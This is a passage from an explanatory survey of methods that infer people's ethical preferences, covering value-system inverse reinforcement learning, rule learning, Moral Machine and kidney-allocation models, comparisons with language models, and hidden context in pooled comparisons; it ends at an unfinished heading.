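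The second stage infers one person's preferences from how they act. It uses maximum entropy IRL but keeps the rewards from the first stage fixed, so the program only has to find one weight per value. The demonstrations can show that someone gives more weight to professionalism than to saving lives whatever the consequences, but they can't change what professionalism means.

### Firefighters and drivers

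The first test simulates a fire in a high-rise building, with 1,200 possible situations. A firefighter can evacuate people, contain the fire, attack it directly, prepare equipment or gather information. One value is professionalism, which means following good practice, such as having the right equipment ready before containing a fire. The other is proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. Evacuating people from a severe fire in a building the firefighter knows little about scores high on proximity but lower on professionalism, because it puts the firefighter's life at risk.

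The researchers trained the first stage on 10,000 pairs of trajectories for each value and repeated everything 10 times. In tests on 1,000 new pairs, the learned rewards, combined with various weights, ranked the pairs in the same order as the true rewards in about 99% of cases.

The second stage used six simulated firefighters, with weights ranging from all proximity to all professionalism, and recovered every weight to within 0.002. The weights visibly changed behaviour. From the all-proximity firefighter to the all-professionalism one, the average professionalism score over a run rose from 4.25 to 4.91 and the average proximity score fell from 3.50 to 2.92.

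The second test uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. Drivers care about sustainability (low fuel use), efficiency (short travel time) and comfort, which in this model is lower on faster roads. After training on 7,000 pairs per value, the first stage ranked every test pair correctly. The task was easy, though, because the first stage's three inputs were fuel use, comfort cost and travel time, and each value was simply one of them.

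In the second stage, the learned weights produced the same routes as the true weights in every run, apart from ties, but some of the learned weights were clearly wrong. The table shows six of the ten simulated drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column gives the share of random pairs of trajectories that the learned reward function ranked correctly.

| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
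|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The method gives sustainability 15% of the weight for the second driver, who doesn't care about it. It also makes efficiency and comfort look about equally important to him, when efficiency counts twice as much. This happens because roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver who worries about the climate often take the same route. The error hardly matters for a navigation program, but it is serious in a study of ethical preferences because it credits someone with a concern he doesn't have.

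### What the simulations leave untested

Neither test involved human participants. A program computed the comparison labels exactly from the true rewards, so the results don't show how well the first stage works when experts are inconsistent or disagree. The method also assumes that everyone understands each value in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that this can fail, since fairness can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of the work. If two nurses have the same weights but understand fairness in these two ways, the method would wrongly attribute their different behaviour to different weights.

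The researchers gave the second stage the simulated agents' actual policies, so it didn't use demonstrations either. Having a policy is like watching an agent for an unlimited time. The agents also chose by the kind of weighted sum that the method assumes. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can recover weights when its assumptions hold, but that correlated values can still cause errors even then.

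Real people also act for reasons that aren't on the list of values, but in the model such reasons only break ties. A commuter who drives fast because she is late for work would therefore appear to value efficiency strongly, just as the soft-constraint method turned the driver's worry about his suspension into a penalty. The researchers have tried a related method with yes-or-no comparisons on real data about one-off choices, but they have not yet tested sequences of actions with real data.

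The weighted sum is also restrictive because it can't represent the kidney rule, in which a large enough gap in life expectancy decides the outcome regardless of the number of dependents. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on the context, possibly through rules or decision trees. For example, a driver might favour efficiency on the motorway and sustainability in a crowded neighbourhood. The result would resemble a reward tree with a set of weights in each leaf, and would still be readable.

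### Whether a norm can be a number

In 2017, Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz raised a more basic objection in *Value alignment or misalignment*. They argued that norms, the rules about what people must or must not do, shouldn't be represented as reward functions, because people can't use a reward function to state, justify or revise a prohibition.

A hospital robot, for example, must not open a patient's file without consent. A reward function can give opening the file without consent a penalty of 50, but a long detour might have the same penalty, and the robot would open the file for a benefit of 51. If a patient asks why the robot left the file closed, the only explanation it can give is a number fitted to what nurses did. If a new law lets emergency staff skip the consent form, somebody has to work out which numbers to change or collect new demonstrations.

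Arnold and colleagues also stressed that norms extend over time. Someone has a duty to return a book only if she borrowed it, so a reward that depends only on where the book is now can't capture the duty.

A designer can partly answer this objection by adding "borrowed" to the description of the situation, and a penalty of a million would keep the file closed in practice. But the designer would have to choose that number, because it can't be inferred from demonstrations. The woman who never treads on the flower bed attaches a high penalty to doing so, but we can't tell how high, and the same is true of nurses who never open a file without consent. IRL is therefore least informative about the size of a penalty when people treat a rule as absolute.

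The value-system method illustrates the problem. It models only the consequences of norms, such as a chance that someone detects and punishes a violation, and not the norms themselves. An agent that considers only the punishment has no reason to obey a norm when it is sure that nobody will find out.

### Rules that a program can learn and explain

Kasenberg and Scheutz instead write norms in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It makes rules such as "Never open the file until the patient has consented" easy to write. In 2017 they had a program search for formulas that fit demonstrated behaviour. *Inverse norm conflict resolution* (2018) starts from a given set of norms and uses demonstrations to learn how much each one counts when an agent can't obey them all. The value-system method also fixes the content before learning the weights, but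 with temporal logic a person can read, delete or replace each rule separately.

This answers the complaint about stating and revising prohibitions better than the one about justifying them. If nurses always take the left-hand corridor, a program could infer a rule that they must, and that rule would look just like the rule about consent. The nurses' behaviour doesn't show that getting consent is a duty while taking that corridor is only a habit.

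In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), someone supplies the missing justification. A robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It could push off anyone standing on the bridge, and people who fall into the river will drown unless the robot rescues them.

The robot's moral knowledge consists of default rules, which link a fact to a duty and can be overridden by other rules. One rule links "a person is in the water" to a duty to rescue, and another links "a person is on the bridge" to a duty not to push. When the robot can't fulfil both duties, a priority order determines which one it follows.

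The robot learns these rules from a moral judge, which could be a group of people affected by the system. Suppose it doesn't yet have the rescue rule and drives past someone who is drowning. The judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. Similar feedback sets the priorities among the rules. The robot can then handle duties differently, blocking any action that would push someone off the bridge but using ordinary reinforcement learning to practise rescues.

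In this example, the finished rules resemble a short policy tree that tests whether someone is in the water and whether someone is on the bridge. The robot can explain an action by naming the fact that led to it, and the judge can revise a rule without retraining everything. A policy tree learned from behaviour would test whichever facts best predicted the action, whether or not they were reasons for it.

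In the thesis's experiments, a rule-based program stood in for the moral judge. Dargasz reports that the prototype learned its duties from this feedback and acted on them, but discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a weakness. For instance, if rescue ranks first, the robot might push one person off the bridge to reach another without weighing how likely each is to drown. Dargasz considers that arguably justifiable, but many people would not. The method also does not infer ethics from how people act, because the judge says directly what counts as a reason.

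A compromise is to keep the reward function but let explicit rules shape it. In a 2021 system by Rémy Chaput and colleagues, judging agents use such rules to assess what learning agents do in a simulated electricity grid, and the learning agents receive these judgements as rewards. People can read and edit the rules, but the agents must learn again after each change, and their policies are no easier to read. Designers also supply the rules, so the system doesn't infer anyone's preferences from their actions.

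Abel and colleagues criticised systems that rely on rules written in advance, because such systems can't reason about a case that no rule covers or act sensibly while unsure which rule is right. Learning rules from behaviour or from a judge reduces the problem of uncovered cases. The problem of uncertainty remains if the program commits to one set of rules. Abel and colleagues designed their hidden utility function to handle that uncertainty.

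### How common IRL is in machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to make autonomous systems behave ethically. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed research in this field that used reinforcement learning and appeared before January 2024. Of the 42 papers they sorted by type of reinforcement learning, seven used IRL or a variant of it, 13 used multi-objective methods and 14 used ordinary reinforcement learning. They put two papers in two groups each. The IRL count is slightly low because they listed the Pac-Man system, which also uses IRL, only under multi-objective methods.

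The seven also include work only weakly connected with ethics. In one, a robot chef learns to cook meals that its owner will like. Vishwanath and colleagues remark that some such examples seem to be more about preferences in general than about ethics. They also found that many papers never specify which ethical theory they use or whose ethics the system is supposed to learn.

Very few teams used the same test environments, and most compared their systems only with versions that didn't represent ethics. The experiments with soft constraints, value systems and default rules each used a different simulated world, so their results can't show which approach best captures what people think is right.

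## Learning ethical preferences from answers to dilemmas

A driver who slows down outside a school may have ethical reasons or selfish ones, such as avoiding a fine or a jolt from a speed bump, and his driving doesn't show which. Researchers can remove some of this ambiguity by asking people to choose between two hypothetical cases. If the cases are two patients who differ only in age and in how much they drink, those selfish reasons can't explain the choice. However, the answer has no consequences for the person giving it, so it may differ from what she would do with real patients.

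Most researchers model answers to dilemmas with a weighted sum, in which every fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Others look for rules, in which one fact can determine the answer or decide whether another fact counts. The two kinds of model often predict the same answers, so it is hard to tell which one describes how people judge.

### Weights for the people on the road

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Visitors choose whether the car stays on course or swerves, which determines who dies. The victims are combinations of 20 characters, including a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million answers.

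Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, first translate the characters into more abstract features. An old woman, for instance, counts once as old and once as female. The value of an outcome is then a weighted sum over everyone it saves:

$$u = w \cdot F$$

Here $F$ counts the features among the survivors and $w$ holds the person's weights. The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference in value between the two outcomes into the probability that the person swerves. If saving a child is worth 1 to a person and saving an old person is worth 0.2, swerving to save two children instead of three old people is worth 1.4 more than not swerving, so the model gives an 80% chance that the person swerves.

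A session on the site has only 13 dilemmas, but the model has 18 weights, so one person's answers can't determine them all. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, vary around a shared average. The program also estimates which weights are correlated. If people who value infants highly usually value pregnant women highly too, a person's answer about an infant also changes the estimate of how much that person values pregnant women.

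To test this, the researchers fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as they increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128. A version that treated everyone separately didn't improve, because it couldn't use one person's answers to learn about another. The drawback of sharing information is that, after eight answers, the model will judge a Dane with unusual views to be more like a typical Dane than she is.

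Kim and colleagues also measured how long 1,727 Americans took to answer. People were slower when the model put the chance of swerving near 50%, which the researchers take as support for their account of how people resolve dilemmas. But someone who works through a list of rules would also be slow when the first few don't decide the case, and a weighted sum would probably be nearly even in many of those cases too.

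### Using a neural network to find missing principles

A readable model can predict badly because people are unpredictable or because it leaves something out. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) uses a neural network to tell these two causes apart. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths took 12.5 million Moral Machine answers in which an empty car must hit the pedestrians on one side of the road or the other, and compared how well five models predicted answers not used in training.

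| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same value | 57.1% |
| One value for people, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate value for each character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The network shows roughly how predictable the answers are, so the gap between the last two rows is what the readable model could still gain. The researchers then proceed as follows:

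1. Find dilemmas where the network predicts people's choices well and the readable model doesn't.
2. Look for something that these dilemmas have in common.
3. Add it to the readable model as a new term, fit the model again and repeat.

In one dilemma, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally, a cat is crossing legally, and the car must swerve to spare the woman. About 78% of people saved her. The network predicted 80%, but the readable model predicted only 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People seem to give special importance to the choice between a human and an animal. The readable model made a similar error with age. When an old man was crossing legally and a boy illegally, it predicted that 65% of people would save the old man, but only 35% did.

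After the researchers added terms for six such types of dilemma, the readable model reached 77.1%. A term like "human against animal" depends on both sides at once, much like the first test in a comparison tree. But it isn't an absolute rule, because people may favour the animals or prefer the humans only slightly when all the humans are criminals. On this evidence, a weighted sum with some rule-like terms describes the answers well.

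The network became more accurate than the simpler models only with more than about 100,000 answers, so an ordinary laboratory experiment would probably have missed these terms. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) continues the procedure for several more rounds and ends with a readable model about as accurate as the network. A researcher still chooses each new term, which helps keep accidental patterns out of the model but makes the result depend on which principles the researcher can recognise.

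Even the network is wrong almost a quarter of the time. Much of this error probably comes from disagreement between people, since the network is given no information about who is answering. In the dilemma with the cat, the best possible guess is that the respondent saves the woman, which is wrong for the 22% who don't.

### A network small enough to take apart

Another option is to make the network itself easier to examine. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that has only 104,000 parameters. Each input item combines a type of character, how many there are and which side they are on. The model correctly predicted 77.1% of answers to dilemmas outside its training data. This is close to the earlier network's score, but the two studies used different selections of answers.

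The researchers generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas to measure how each character affects the network's predictions, adjusting for group size. A pregnant woman raised the predicted chance of saving her group by about 12 percentage points, and a baby in a stroller raised it by 11. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4. These numbers show biases in the combined answers, but they don't describe any one respondent.

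Goel and colleagues also extracted one weight per character from the network and added up the weights on each side. Choosing the side with the higher total matched the network's choice in 92.1% of cases, compared with 77.7% for always guessing the more common side. So the network had learned something close to a weighted sum, although its design did not require one.

Finding where the network computes this was much harder. The researchers identified 45 neurons, out of 256 in one part of the second layer, that seemed to carry the total. Switching them off reduced the agreement only to 90.8%, so most of the calculation must happen elsewhere or have a backup. Even a small network is far harder to read than a list of weights.

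### Rules from ethicists' judgments

GenEth, a program from 2014, learns rules from ethicists instead of weights from a crowd. For each dilemma, an ethicist says which of two actions is right and scores how far each one satisfies or violates the relevant duties. The program learns its rules from the differences between the two actions' scores.

Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take a medicine and he refuses. The robot can notify a supervisor or do nothing. If the medicine would only make him a little more comfortable, notifying does 1 point more good but respects his autonomy 2 points less, and the ethicist says not to notify. If missing the dose would seriously harm him, notifying prevents 3 points more harm at the same cost to his autonomy, and the ethicist says to notify. The program searches for a rule using a technique called inductive logic programming:

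1. Start with the most general rule, "always notify". This gets the first case wrong.
2. Add conditions until the rule no longer recommends anything the ethicist rejected. Here, "notify if this prevents at least 1 point more harm" is enough.
3. If the rule now misses a case where the ethicist wanted to notify, add an alternative rule that covers it.
4. Stop when the rules agree with every judgment.

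In a test of GenEth, ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 questions (88%). An earlier medical system with the same approach had three duties and 18 possible cases. It needed four judged cases to find a principle that covered the other 14.

The resulting rules are easy to read and resemble a comparison tree, because each condition sets a threshold on a difference between two options. But the search requires consistent answers, because if an ethicist judges the same case differently on two days, no set of rules can agree with both judgments. A noisy-choice model can treat one of the answers as less likely, which makes it more practical for surveys of the public.

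### From survey answers to kidney transplants

Some people who need a kidney have a willing but incompatible donor. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and colleagues used the public's moral choices to break these ties.

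Freedman and colleagues' survey described eight patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data, reports that 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs. Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each profile. Among the sets of swaps with the most transplants, the kidney exchange algorithm then picked the one whose patients had the highest total score.

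The total number of transplants therefore stays the same, but the patients who receive them may change. Giving each profile its own score also avoids any assumption about how age and drinking combine. However, the eight scores don't cover a 50-year-old who has two drinks a day. To score her, an analyst has to assume how scores change between the profiles, usually by using a weighted sum.

### When the same person answers differently

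A survey that asks each question once can't show whether people would give the same answer again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between kidney patients in 60 scenarios a day over 10 days. Six scenarios appeared twice every day, so someone who completed all the sessions answered each of these 20 times. Some answers changed, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that AI tools built on such answers may not match people's moral values.

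Later work on the same data gives a rough limit on how common these reversals can be. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted a separate model to each participant's answers to the other, randomly chosen scenarios. The best models predicted about 90% of the answers kept out of training. Suppose a person's answers to a scenario vary at random around a stable tendency. No model can then do better on average than always predicting her more common answer, so her less common answer can make up at most about 10% of the total. Two answers to the same question would therefore differ at most about

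$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$$

of the time. This limit applies to random pairs of patients, many of which are easy to decide. The repeated scenarios included controversial ones, where reversals could be more common.

When people answer the same dilemma differently at different times, no model can predict every answer, whether it uses weights or rules. If a woman chooses Patient A over Patient B in 80% of her answers to a hard question, a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time, and no model can do better. If researchers ask her only once, there is a 20% chance that they record B, and a decision tree may add a branch to fit that answer. Asking five times and keeping the majority answer reduces the chance of recording B to about 6%.

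The 80% can also mean different things. The Bradley-Terry model treats it as a moderate preference for A, with a difference in value of about 1.4. But if she chose B on the first two days and A on the other eight, she may have changed her mind and now strongly prefer A. The order of her answers helps to distinguish between these explanations, but a survey that includes the question only once doesn't record it.

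### What people say they are doing

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who explained their reasoning as they chose which patient should get a kidney.

Ten of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some, for instance, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Some counted how many facts favoured each patient, a shortcut psychologists call tallying. A weighted sum of the original facts can't represent either rule exactly, because it gives a third dependent as much weight as the first and depends on the size of every difference.

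Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. Most models treat such changes as noise, but people who have never thought about kidney allocation may be working out what they believe. An average of their earlier and later answers could describe a view they never held. Six participants were unsure about some of their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. A record of which patient they chose does not include these doubts.

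Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in this area, but 17 wanted people to use it cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One worried that AI systems "don't think like a human". People may also be wrong about their own thinking. Someone who chose the younger patient on instinct can make up a rule about life expectancy when an interviewer asks for a reason.

### A model built from mental shortcuts

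Cousins and colleagues designed a model to capture the shortcuts that people describe. They call it cognitively faithful, and it has two stages, editing and comparison:

1. Convert each fact about a patient into a score. The program learns the conversion from the person's choices, so it can find a threshold, a diminishing effect or no effect at all. The only restriction is that the score can't rise and then fall as the fact increases, or the reverse.
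2. If necessary, let one fact change how the others count. The program picks this fact by checking which choice best predicts answers it has set aside.
3. Add up the scores for each patient and subtract one total from the other.
4. Turn the difference into a probability with the logistic function, or simply choose the patient with the higher total.

Without step 2, the formula is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i h_i(A_i) - \sum_i h_i(B_i)\right)$$

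where $A_i$ is the $i$-th fact about Patient A and $h_i$ is the learned conversion. If every $h_i$ is a straight line, this is an ordinary weighted sum.

Suppose someone gives a patient 0 points for having no dependents, 2 for one and 2.2 for two. She also gives 1.2 points for three extra decades of life, but only if the patient has no dependents. Patient A has one dependent, and Patient B has none but would gain three decades. The totals are 2 and 1.2, so she chooses A with a probability of 69%. A second dependent would raise this only to 73%. If each dependent were worth 2 points, as in a weighted sum, the second would raise it to 94%.

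With step 2, the model combines a tree and a sum. The tree first sorts patients by the fact that changes how the other facts count, such as whether they have dependents, and each leaf has its own set of scores. Letting the weights in a value system depend on the context would produce a very similar model, a reward tree with different weights in each leaf.

Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from a few axioms, or basic assumptions. For example, the order in which the patients appear shouldn't matter, and the chances of choosing A over B and B over C should determine the chance of choosing A over C. They present the axioms as weaker than those of classical choice theory, but the main ones together still imply that each patient has a single score. The model therefore can't represent a cycle like the one produced by the invented kidney rule.

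Tallying can produce a cycle too. Suppose three patients score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three facts, with higher scores better. The first beats the second on two facts, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. The model can therefore only approximate tallying, a shortcut that people reported using. In tests with five simulated decision-makers, the model was more accurate than the logistic model and a neural network for all but the one that used pure tallying. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms describe an ideal way of deciding, which people don't always follow.

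### Sums, rules and trees on the same choices

The researchers compared their model with others on Boerstler and colleagues' data. Study One had 15 participants and four features per patient, and Study Two had 40 participants and five features per patient. The table shows average accuracy on answers the models hadn't seen. The logistic model is a weighted sum.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
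|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than the weighted sum. People may still have used thresholds often, because the two models can predict the same choices even when someone does. Most features had only three possible values, such as 0, 1 or 2 dependents. If a person cares only whether a patient has any dependents, a weighted sum still favours the same patient on this point unless one patient has one dependent and the other has two, which happens in about 22% of random pairs. In other pairs, the models can differ only in how much weight they give to dependents. Either difference changes the choice only if the other facts are fairly evenly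 balanced.

The single tree was the least accurate of these five models in both studies, but the comparison may have been unfair to it. The researchers gave the logistic model the differences between the two patients' features. They don't describe doing this for the tree, so it might have had to learn two rules for each preference. Each tree also had only about 230 to 270 answers to learn from.

In Dickerson and colleagues' study, a decision tree predicted people's choices about as well as a neural network and a language model did. The study had 132 people each make 40 choices between patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. The models learned from each person's first 30 choices and predicted the last 10. The tree was right 77.6% of the time, the neural network 76.6%, and the best language model, after training on the same choices, 76.7%. The tree's lead is only about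 13 answers out of 1,320. Trees probably do relatively well here because there are only three features and almost 4,000 training answers.

### Language models, disagreement and indecision

The main aim of that study was to compare language models with people. It covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two DeepSeek models and several others, the newest from 2025. In 14 choices between two patients, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people about age and drinking, but not about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred patients with fewer dependents.

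The differences were larger when the models had to weigh one fact against another. People made trade-offs. They usually put age ahead of drinking, but sometimes chose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Four models behaved as if they followed a strict rule. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

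Dickerson and colleagues also gave the models some of Boerstler and colleagues' scenarios. When one patient was better in every respect, the models usually made the same choice as over 90% of people. In controversial scenarios, most of the models often preferred the patient whom most people had rejected. The models put more weight on expected years of life and on working hours after the transplant, while people put more on waiting time and obesity.

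The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of a model's repeated answers. A single model therefore doesn't reproduce the range of views in a population, which matters if it is supposed to represent one. Much of the human variation comes from people disagreeing with each other, so we can't conclude that a model is more certain than an individual person.

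When people and models could express indecision by flipping a coin, people did so far more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more than the other models, but still much less than people. Offering reasons for not choosing, such as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference overall.

Those reasons also show that a weighted sum can't distinguish indifference from a hard choice. The difference between two patients' scores is near zero when they are almost identical, but it can also be near zero when one has three children and the other would live 20 years longer. The person may not mind who gets the kidney in the first case and may find the choice agonising in the second, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts about a 50% chance of her choosing either patient in both cases.

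Training on people's choices made some of the language models more indecisive, but often in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of people's coin flips. The accuracy of the tree and the neural network also fell, to 64% and 67%, once a coin flip was a possible answer. People's indecision seems harder to predict than their choices.

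### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

A person who gives a kidney to a 30-year-old rather than a 70-year-old may value youth itself or expect the younger patient to gain more years of life. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by asking people what a transplant system should achieve. They then use an optimisation program to work out which patients should get the hearts.

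Their questions compare the results of two policies. In one example, the second policy gains 10.4 years of life per heart instead of 9.7 and keeps more people alive on the waiting list, but it gives fewer transplants to people from disadvantaged communities. The program assumes that each person judges policies by a weighted sum of six such measures.

Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose there are two goals, years of life and survival while waiting. One policy scores 0.6 on the first goal and 0.4 on the second, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. Someone who prefers the first policy must give years of life more than 57% of the total weight. The program chooses its next question to divide the remaining range. After up to 30 questions of this kind, it switches to a slower method that is guaranteed to finish if the answers are consistent.

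The 26 people who completed the survey answered about 40 questions each. On average, they gave 37% of the weight to years of life gained and 28% to survival on the waiting list. The two goals concerning disadvantaged patients got 10% and 9%. When the researchers asked 10 more random questions, the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% after excluding questions the person said were too close to call.

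Thirteen participants had also explained their answers in writing. Language models given these explanations predicted at most 79.2% of the group's answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. The gap is only four answers out of 130, but it suggests that the explanations didn't contain much useful information that the weights didn't capture, or that the language models couldn't use it.

The weighted sum is also a practical choice, because few people would answer as many questions as more general preferences could require. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we assume only that more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome may require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of goals.

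The researchers used the average weights to design an allocation policy and tested it in a simulation based on US records from 2019. Measured by those weights, the new policy achieved 95% of the value of the best allocation possible with perfect knowledge of the future, while the current US policy achieved 66%. However, a simple policy that always chose the patient predicted to gain the most years of life reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the exact weights. The elicited weights helped raise the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities from 60.8% under the simple policy to 66.2%.

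The 95% shows that the program is good at pursuing its six goals, but not that those goals cover everything people care about. Someone might believe that doctors should never hold drinking against a patient, even to save more years of life. She can't express this belief by comparing totals, because it is about how the system makes decisions.

### Similar accuracy, different reasoning

The results for one participant in Study One show why a model's predictive accuracy is a poor guide to how a person reasons. The two-stage model predicted 78% of this participant's choices, the logistic model 76% and the decision tree 70%. According to the two-stage model, years of life mattered only for patients without dependents, and having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one. The tree captured both patterns, while the logistic model captured neither, even though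 it predicted more of the choices than the tree did.

Nobody knows whether the participant really followed those rules, but the researchers do know the rules their simulated decision-makers followed. One gave a point to the patient with more years to gain, a point to each patient with any dependents and a point to each who had waited more than six years, then added random noise. The two-stage model recovered the thresholds for dependents and waiting time and predicted 76% of the choices. The logistic model missed both thresholds and predicted 74%. Because the noise lowered every model's score, the two-stage model scored only two percentage points higher, even though its account of the rules was mostly correct and the logistic model's was misleading.

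High accuracy still rules out accounts that predict badly, and it may be all that someone needs to forecast answers to similar questions. But to learn how a person decides, researchers need questions for which the accounts make different predictions. Suppose two patients differ only in their number of dependents, and each dependent adds 1 point to a weighted sum. If the first patient has two dependents and the second has one, the weighted sum predicts that the person chooses the first 73% of the time, while a rule based only on whether a patient has any dependents predicts 50%. Study One included no patients with more than two dependents, but if the first patient had five, the weighted sum would predict 98% and the rule would still predict 50%, so a few answers would be enough to tell them apart.

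## Whose choices count, and whether they show what is right

Better questions can show how one person decides, but a hospital that allocates kidneys is accountable to many people, who may decide in incompatible ways. Even if they all agreed, they could all be wrong, and more data and better algorithms don't remove either problem.

### When a divided group looks undecided

Suppose half of a group ranks patients for a kidney only by the decades of life they would gain, and the other half only by their number of dependents. Xavier would gain 3 decades and has no dependents, while Yasmin would gain 1 decade and has 2 dependents. The first half always chooses Xavier and the second half always chooses Yasmin, so the pooled choices split evenly. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices gives the two patients equal value, which would describe a person who is indifferent between them,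 but everyone in the group has a consistent preference.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. Here, the hidden context is the identity of the person answering. They prove that a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear.

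Under this rule, including a patient whom nobody ranks first can decide the choice between two others. The first half of the group ranks the patients Xavier, Yasmin, Zoe, and the second half ranks them Yasmin, Zoe, Xavier. Zoe, whom nobody ranks first, would gain less than a decade and has 1 dependent.

| Patient | Share who prefer this patient | Borda score | Value in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
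| Xavier | 50% over Yasmin, 50% over Zoe | 50% | 0 |
| Yasmin | 50% over Xavier, 100% over Zoe | 75% | 0.76 |
| Zoe | 50% over Xavier, 0% over Yasmin | 25% | −0.76 |

The model now predicts that Yasmin beats Xavier 68% of the time, although the group is still evenly split between them. People also have a reason to lie. If the first half pretends to prefer Zoe to Yasmin, all three patients score 50% and Yasmin loses her lead. Voting theorists have long known that Borda elections have this weakness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose comparisons train a language model have the same incentive to lie.

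Pooling also hides how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a minor nuisance, so they each lose 1 unit of benefit, while each of the others gains 10. Mentioning the grant gains 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The learned ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The researchers also note that it could be dangerous to favour whoever has the most extreme preferences.

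Their remedy is to learn a range of values for each option instead of a single number. For the three patients, such a model could fit the record exactly by placing Yasmin above Zoe and giving Xavier a value that is higher than both of theirs half the time and lower than both the rest of the time. Xavier's wide range is a sign that something is missing from the data, but the range would look the same if everyone decided about Xavier by flipping a coin.

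The researchers tested this on comparisons used to train chatbots, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers used a score near the bottom of each response's range, the better of their two models preferred the harmful response for 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

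A comparison tree can show where a group's choices split. Ignoring ties, everyone in the invented group chooses a patient who is better on both facts, so the leaves for those cases show 100% for that patient. When the facts conflict, the leaf shows 50% for each patient, however large the differences are. A weighted sum wrongly predicts a growing majority for Xavier as his extra years increase. But the 50% leaf doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. To find out, researchers need to record who gave each answer.

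### A vote among learned models

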